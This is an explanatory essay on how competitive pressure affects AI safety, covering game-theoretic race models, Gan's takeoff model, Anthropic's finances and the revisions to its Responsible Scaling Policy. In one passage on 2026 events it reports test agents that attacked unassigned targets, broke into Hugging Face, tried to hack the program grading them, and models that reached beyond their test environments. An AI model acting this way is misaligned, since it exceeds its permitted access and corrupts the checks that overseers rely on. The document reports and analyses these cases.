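# Governments and companies as stewards of AI safety under competitive pressure

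## What is the problem, and who could solve it?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train competing models. Few others can afford to join them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Leaders of several of these companies say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but they keep competing to build more powerful versions of it. A company that is more cautious than its competitors can fall behind them, which raises the question of who should decide how much safety is enough.

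Two kinds of harm dominate the argument over speed. One is misuse, where a criminal group or a state uses an AI system to attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The other is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues describe as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. From evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing systems were not capable of this but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Nine months later, Amodei (2026), who has a close view of the technology as chief executive of Anthropic, was more worried. His personal forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (systems that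 carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) might be able to hijack machines across the whole internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A company might press on despite such a risk partly because of an externality, a cost of its actions that falls on others and that it therefore leaves out of its own calculation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians as well as Volkswagen's customers inside the car.

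Suppose, to use invented figures, that releasing a model three months early earns its developer an extra $2 billion and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the world would do better if the developer waited. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is $1 billion, so early release looks worthwhile to the company. Making it legally liable for all the damage would not change this, because the company could not pay that much. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that a developer whose losses stop at its ability to pay will probably give rare disasters too little weight.

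In most industries, customers, courts and regulators make firms bear some of the costs of the harm they cause. Askell and colleagues expect this pressure to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, harms such as a general loss of trust in online information are hard to trace to one company, and future generations cannot sue. They also admit that it is too bleak to see companies as driven only by profit, since the people who run and staff them care what their products do.

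*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a catastrophe from advanced AI would strike the competing developers along with everyone else, whereas a factory owner can avoid his own smoke by living upwind. The heads of the companies know this. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. So the developers may have a coordination problem among themselves as well as a conflict with the public. Each might prefer that everyone move at a slower, safer pace, but be unwilling to slow down first.

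### Two games

Competitive pressure holds governments and companies back. A developer that moves more slowly than its rivals expects to lose revenue, investment, staff or strategic position. At worst, this pressure leads to a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety effort in turn because each fears losing to one that cuts more. The opposite is a race to the top, in which rivals raise their standards in turn because customers, staff or regulators reward the safer firm.

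Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces the problem to a small table with two developers, A and B. Each can slow down to give safety work the time it needs, or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. Higher numbers are better, and each payoff already includes the developer's own share of the danger.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
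|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing is a point better in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a version of this game a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences.

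If A and B promise each other to slow down and A believes B completely, A can get 3 by slowing down or 4 by racing, so it races. More trust doesn't help, because A gains by cheating a rival that keeps its promise.

A penalty does work. If someone fines a developer 2 points for racing, the developer gets 2 points for racing against a slow rival, compared with 3 for slowing, and −1 for racing against another racer, compared with 0 for slowing. Slowing is now better whatever the rival does. Any fine above 1 point is enough if racers are always caught. If inspectors catch only half of them, the fine has to be above 2. This is why the prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement by someone who can detect racing and penalize it.

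Suppose instead that racing against a slow rival has a payoff of only 2 from the start, perhaps because a lead is worth less than people thought or because a system built in a hurry is more likely to fail. This is the assurance game, also often called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

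If B slows, A now gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it slows too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing, so it races. Both slowing and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, because neither side gains by switching alone. A doesn't need the threat of punishment to keep a promise to slow, but it does need to be confident enough that B will keep the promise too.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing then gives A an average of 3*p* points, while racing gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better for A when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing also gives 3*p*, but racing gives 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, so racing is one point better even when A is certain that B will slow.

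Askell and colleagues write out this comparison for any set of payoffs. They find that restraint becomes more attractive to a developer when it trusts its rival more, gains more from joint restraint, loses less if the rival cheats, gains less from cheating itself, and does worse if everybody cheats. Small changes can matter. In the assurance game, for example, if a slow developer that loses to a racer keeps some loyal customers and gets 0.5 instead of 0, the confidence it needs drops from one half to one third.

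Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces a shift in the study of races between states. Earlier models described a race to the bottom, while Katzke, Futerman and Young claim that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing maximises dangers such as war between great powers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, uses the prisoner's dilemma for races over capabilities and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices.

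The case for racing to AGI depends heavily on what a state gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma between states, which they think advocates of racing have in mind. They then argue that racing alone is worth less than this model assumes, because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and a leader in a hurry might lose control of what it had built. They therefore lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters. But these two payoffs are now tied, so even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back still makes racing the better choice. Their case therefore also depends on their other arguments, especially the claim that a state which holds back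 makes its opponents substantially less likely to race.

It may be harder to deny that companies would gain from winning the race. A state in that account races for the power to dominate others, while a company needs only customers to profit from a lead. But Askell and colleagues note that firms that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can build on the pioneers' research. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less than the developers assume.

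Both tables also treat a long contest as a single move. Real developers interact repeatedly, so each can respond to a rival's cheating in the next round, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to look like an assurance game. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-move games make cooperation look harder than it is. But if AI progress is so fast that one leap settles the contest, developers would have no next round in which to respond. Real restraint also comes in degrees. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, models two firms that choose a speed at every moment. A company may also cut safety without meaning to, or keep its word in a way that its rivals cannot see.

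Neither table includes a payoff for the public. Two developers could agree on a pace that suits them both and still expose everyone else to more risk than people would accept. Solving the game between companies therefore does not remove the externality, which matters for deciding who should be in charge.

### Four possible stewards

A steward is whoever decides how much safety is enough and can enforce that decision. The four main candidates are a single company, several companies acting together, a national government, and several governments acting together.

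A single company controls its internal policy, so it can test for longer, hold back a release, abandon a line of research or let outsiders inspect its work. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures are voluntary commitments, which are safety promises that a company can change without legal penalty. In the tables, a company chooses its own row but cannot change the numbers. It can raise its rivals' estimate of *p* by being open about what it does, which could be decisive in an assurance game but would achieve nothing in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

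Companies acting together can exchange pledges, write shared standards and set up a body to check on members. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care, which observers generally consider less successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear institute may do better because it is backed by a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions. If they are right, the best example of an industry policing itself owes some of its success to the state. Joint action must also comply with competition law, which exists to stop rivals from making deals at the public's expense.

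A national government can change developers' incentives. A law with fines can reduce the payoff from racing or remove the option. Liability for harm makes a developer take into account some of the damage to outsiders, up to the limit of what it can pay. Mandatory audits give buyers and rivals information they could not get themselves. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces together already prevent it. They are less sure that the same will hold for AI. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, badly designed rules can add to the danger, and AI companies can generally move to another country.

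That last difficulty gives governments a reason to act together. Two states whose companies compete can face the situation in either table, just as the companies do, and no higher authority can reliably fine the one that cheats. The states can use agreements and verification, which means checking that the other side does what it promised. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an enforceable agreement would turn caution into a competitive advantage if breaking the rules were worse for a party than following them, but most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition.

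### The events of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By Amodei's account, the agents acted as a devoted collective, attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work, though no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists further cases at Anthropic and Meta in which models reached beyond their test environments. In September Amodei called for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Over the autumn, AP reported, many AI leaders said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising the technology. On 29 September President Donald Trump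 and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. The accord sets no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress in midterm elections that, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, showed voters' frustration over high prices, the Iran war and corruption. By early December several AI bills were circulating in Congress, some with support from both parties, but lawmakers had not agreed which core ideas should become law.

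## Why might one company be unable to slow down alone?

The reward for racing, which the payoff tables for the two games take as given, depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting back on safety and how much it earns by arriving early. Researchers have modelled both, and company accounts now give some idea of the sums involved.

### How cutting safety wins a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1 and loses to a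 weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 20% if the more cautious team had won.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, but when it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

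Suppose two teams, with *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Both start at complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and so does its rival. They keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. A win is then worth only half as much, so the gain from another 0.01 cut falls to 0.005, which equals the loss, and neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone.

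For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

whenever this is below 1, and complete safety otherwise. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team now wins only one time in five, so it expects to bear the consequences of its own recklessness less often, while a cut in safety still improves its chances by as much as before. Lower enmity helps a great deal. Halving *e* removes the danger altogether with two teams and reduces it from 80% to 60% with five.

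The researchers were surprised to find that information about capabilities raises the chance of disaster. If each of the two teams knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team knows it needs to take bigger risks to compete, and each team ends up setting its safety at half its capability. The more capable team still wins, but its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can't set its safety higher than its lead without risking being overtaken. For example, if it is 0.3 ahead and sets its safety at 0.4, the other team can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just below 0.1. The average gap between two teams is one third, so the chance of disaster is again 67%.

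Armstrong and colleagues find that more information does not always increase the risk. When *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, two teams that know everything about each other run a 67% risk, compared with 78% if each knows only its own capability, though complete ignorance is still safest at 50%. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak and reckless team then has little chance of winning. But the main result is a warning about what companies disclose. Showing rivals how careful a company is may build trust, but showing them how close the race is may make them less careful.

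The same assumptions can be applied to a team that refuses to cut corners, although the formula does not cover this case directly. In the earlier example of two teams that know nothing about capabilities, if one insists on complete safety and the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the rival knew of the refusal in advance, it would do best to raise its own safety to about 0.82, since it could still win two races in three. The chance of disaster would then be about 12%, and even the careful team would do better than in the original race. One company's restraint therefore achieves least when its rivals cannot see it or do not expect it to last.

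Nobody has measured enmity or the value of cutting corners in the real industry, so these percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a company down. Some safety work makes an AI system more useful, and a company has no reason to skip that work.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a large advantage for the winner makes second place so unattractive that players race regardless of how large the catastrophe would be. The paper explains that standard investment theory supports the opposite intuition, that a terrible enough disaster would frighten everyone into waiting, because the value of waiting rises with the damage a mistake would do.

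### Two forces behind the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the competition for a commercial prize from the danger that developers impose on one another. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research, which produces stronger models. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest. If all three use half their computing power for capability research, the period lasts 18 months.

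In the model, danger rises with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A developer that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. With Gan's main set of numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the overall danger more than the longer exposure raises it.

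A company has to cut research heavily to gain much time. Compute doubles every six months and extra research compute has diminishing returns, so lowering the research share from 50% to 25% only lengthens the period from 18 months to 22.

Gan measures the benefit of waiting another month by how many points of accumulated danger it removes. When the total is small, one point is roughly one percentage point of catastrophe probability. Waiting has a cost even without rivals, because future profits are worth less than present ones, and Gan sets this cost at 0.25% a month. If all three developers wait together, none loses its place, so they should keep waiting as long as another month removes at least 0.25 points of danger.

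A developer deciding alone needs a better reason to wait. If it waits, the danger falls for all three companies, but it counts only the benefit to itself, which is a third of the total. The month must therefore remove 0.75 points of danger to make up for the same cost. The developer also loses ground in the contest. Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third. The prize makes up half the industry's final value. These assumptions add another 7.5 points, so the developer will wait only if the month removes about 8.3 points, or 33 times what the three would require if they moved together. For *N* developers, the threshold is

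*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is the strength of the contest and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, this is 3 × 0.25% plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5.

When development is already slow, another month of delay removes little danger, because safety knowledge has had time to grow. Developers therefore speed up until a month of delay would reduce the danger just enough for them to accept it. The speed they choose varies greatly depending on what they take into account.

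| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| They act separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |
| One keeps to 0.06% and two respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |

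Removing the prize for speed reduces the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each developer already counts all the danger it adds, the probability is already down to 33%, and removing the prize accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The two shares average 65%, but no single percentage describes the prize's contribution, because the prize and developers' disregard for some of the danger they add strengthen each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it adds finds it easier to justify chasing the prize.

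The common rule stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and almost stops capability research. This pace would maximize the three companies' joint payoff, but Gan does not claim it would be best for society. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the companies. A milder rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months lowers the probability to only 47%.

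More safety research also helps much less if nobody limits capability research. In Gan's model, when every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety, they all put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on capability research, it is 4.1%. Because the model leaves customer revenue out of the developers' goals, the racing developers give customers no compute at all, which no real company could afford for long. The model therefore probably exaggerates how hard real developers would race.

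The last row of the table shows what happens when one company slows down alone. Its two rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, since they now compete mainly with each other. But the company achieves only 27% of the risk reduction it would get if the same limit bound everyone. Similarly, under a less drastic limit of 5% of compute for research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 65% if one company complies, compared with 40% if all three do.

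Gan's result for the number of competitors agrees with that of Armstrong and colleagues in most cases. Two developers choose a research share of 11% and run a 53% risk, while four spend all compute not reserved for safety on research and run an 81% risk. If each extra developer also adds a danger of its own, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

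If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, rather than just revealing who is ahead, nobody could gain a lead, and each company's research would advance them all together. Gan finds that they would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real publication falls well short of this because companies release findings late, keep some private and cannot stop foreign rivals from using them.

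### How much to trust the numbers

Most of the model's inputs are judgments. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and then chooses the contest strength that would make them do it. We therefore can't use the model to find out whether companies are racing this hard, only how strong the contest would have to be if they were.

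Company data allows a limited check of the model's assumptions. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, compared with 55% in the racing model. The 73% may include internal work that does not advance capabilities. Anthropic has said that safety took about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the model, safety takes about 9% of the compute that does not go to customers. By this check, the model's assumptions are not far more reckless than actual practice.

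The conclusion also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. If the probability of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest's average contribution falls to 44%. Below about 11.8%, the calibration fails because waiting removes so little danger that the ordinary downside of delay and each company's neglect of the others' losses would push developers beyond the assumed 50% research share without any contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10% for catastrophe, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than estimates that do.

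The calibration fails again if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and going slowly has less benefit. However, if Gan keeps the original contest strength instead of refitting it, developers in a 12-month takeoff still race at the maximum speed the model allows.

Perhaps the biggest uncertainty is whether time makes AI safer, which depends on how well it is used. In this model, if safety knowledge did not accumulate, slowing down would only prolong exposure to danger, so a single company would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

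### The price of falling behind

How much a company would lose by pausing depends partly on how quickly others overtake it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These changes include cases where a company overtook its own model.

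Leads can also be small. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company made no progress for three months while its rivals kept to this trend, it would lose about 3.5 points relative to them, more than enough to erase a one-point lead. After four months, it might be level with models that anyone can download, which have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on Epoch AI's index.

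However, when the lead changes hands every few weeks, a company that loses it can win it back. If customers return as easily as they leave, a head start may have little lasting value. The value of a lead matters a lot in Gan's model. When the contest is half as strong, three racing developers spend only 8% of their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When it is twice as strong, they race at maximum speed.

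Anthropic's history gives some support to both views. No Anthropic model took the lead on Epoch's index between June 2024 and June 2026. Yet figures collected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator thezvi, imply that the company's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to more than $11 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it evidently did not need the top score to grow. In the third quarter, though, growth slowed to 45%, which thezvi attributes partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's in practical use. A company's growth seems to suffer when its models fall behind in ways customers notice, and this can happen within months.

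New models matter to revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an account of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. Anthropic would not lose that much if it released nothing for six months, since many customers would stay with an older Claude model. But customers can also switch to other companies' models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic going to open models rose from 13% in April to more than half in August.

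Anthropic has committed to paying for computing capacity years in advance. Yeni Şafak puts the total since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, while The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives a figure of $475 billion over the next decade. Customers pay largely according to how much they use, but many of the infrastructure costs are fixed, so a pause would reduce income much more than costs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that even slower growth could leave the company short of cash and more likely to default.

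A listed company also has to explain its choices to investors every quarter. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe even if it had made the right decision. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for the next model. Yeni Şafak reported that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models progress more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer limits.

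Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely the losses are. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's finances also look less fragile than its commitments suggest. At the end of June it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. If payments on its seven-to-ten-year compute contracts were roughly even, that money would cover about two years of them without any revenue. The founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders couldn't vote them out for being cautious.

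Anthropic could therefore survive a pause of several months. It may be less able to survive a long one, or to remain a frontier developer afterwards. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research with AI. Smaller developers with less cash and no founder control would have fewer choices.

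### When buyers reward safety

Competition can also push companies to be more careful. A bank or hospital has good reason to avoid a model that leaks confidential files, even if it is slightly more capable than the alternatives. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems, although it also called the returns on its safety spending unclear, as Wang and Soni reported.

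*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes how this reward might work. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates fees with the firms. Each firm can pay for further safety training before competing for customers.

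Suppose two firms sell close substitutes, rated 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. The most any customer would pay is 1, and each firm has costs of 0.4 per sale, including accidents. If one firm cuts its costs to 0.3 by preventing accidents, its profit in the model rises 63% before it pays for the safety work, while its rival's falls 21%. About a third of the first firm's gain is therefore business taken from its rival, so the investment is worth more to that firm than to the industry as a whole. Tsoy finds that competing firms will generally invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits.

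In both Gan's race model and Tsoy's model, companies have an incentive to take business from rivals. Developers in Gan's model do this by arriving early, while travel agencies in Tsoy's have fewer accidents. Competition can therefore help or harm safety, depending on whether customers respond more to speed or to safety.

The developer at the top of Tsoy's supply chain has weaker incentives and may invest too little in safety, because it has to bargain over fees and cannot collect the full value of its work from the firms that benefit. Tsoy's main model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover what happens when several race to release better models. It also excludes catastrophic risks by design.

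Buyers are likely to have the most influence over frequent harms that they suffer themselves and can trace to a particular model. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows quickly and can switch to another developer. Large buyers can demand tests before they sign a contract, and two of them reportedly account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. This kind of safety work can help a developer compete, so the developer has little reason to fear doing it alone.

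Competitive pressure should outweigh the incentive to be careful when the danger is rare, falls mostly on other people and is hard to check before purchase, especially if an early lead brings lasting profits. A buyer gains little by paying more for a model that is slightly less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Buyers have even less influence over accidents that happen before a model goes on sale, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. A careful company may also lose the reward for its caution because of an incident at another company. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation.

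## What have AI companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for matching precautions to the abilities of its models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the policy's safety procedures. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so Anthropic couldn't avoid the promise by training more efficiently. Judging by the race models, a company would struggle to keep such a promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

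### How the promise changed

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

This kind of rule works only if someone has written down the safeguards for the next level. In 2023 Anthropic had not written them for ASL-4 but promised to do so before it reached ASL-3. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, but in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. By then it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not emerge in neat groups.

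Anthropic also relaxed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the month it began to apply it. From 14 May, the standard no longer required security against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The company argued that a would-be bioweapon maker was more likely to get help by tricking the model than by stealing it. That may well be right, but a standard puts less pressure on a company to slow down if the company can relax it shortly before having to meet it.

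Anthropic's old promise also had an exception for competition. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", according to the text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as applying whatever other developers did, which makes the promise sound firmer than it was.

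On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0. It now keeps two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding one that it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the industry list alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
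- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that alarming test results would persuade governments and other companies to act. In Washington, it found that attention had moved to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. It considers this level "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably take help from national security agencies.

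The last of these reasons is awkward because the 2023 promise was meant for exactly this situation, where Anthropic could build models that it could not secure. Anthropic answers that pausing in that situation would do harm, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

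Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. Gan's model also only partly supports the argument. In it, one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common limit would, but still lowers the risk. For a lone pause to make the world less safe, a careful company at the frontier would have to make its rivals noticeably safer too. There is some evidence that this happens. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, and that some companies later added comparable filters against bioweapons. This is a small race to the top, though mostly over measures Anthropic itself found manageable.

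The timing of the change can also be read in two ways. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said it was getting harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the rules attached to that threshold. A critic could conclude that the company abandoned its promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but wanted to be open about the problem before it reached them.

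In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic thezvi accepts parts of both interpretations. He thinks Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and will rely on arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He also credits the company with honesty, because he thinks breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

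Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains promises that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
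| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are pressing ahead with weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer |

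In an assurance game, a promise to be careful if everyone else is careful can reassure rivals enough to slow down. But a single reckless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise of this kind. Its promise to wait while it is ahead could also be short-lived, because the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted only about seven weeks. In the situation that worries people most, where several developers race with weak safeguards, Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to.

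"Highly capable" is also a high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold increase in a year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold increase, or two years' growth in one. In July Anthropic clarified that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing this threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to cancel out the gain.

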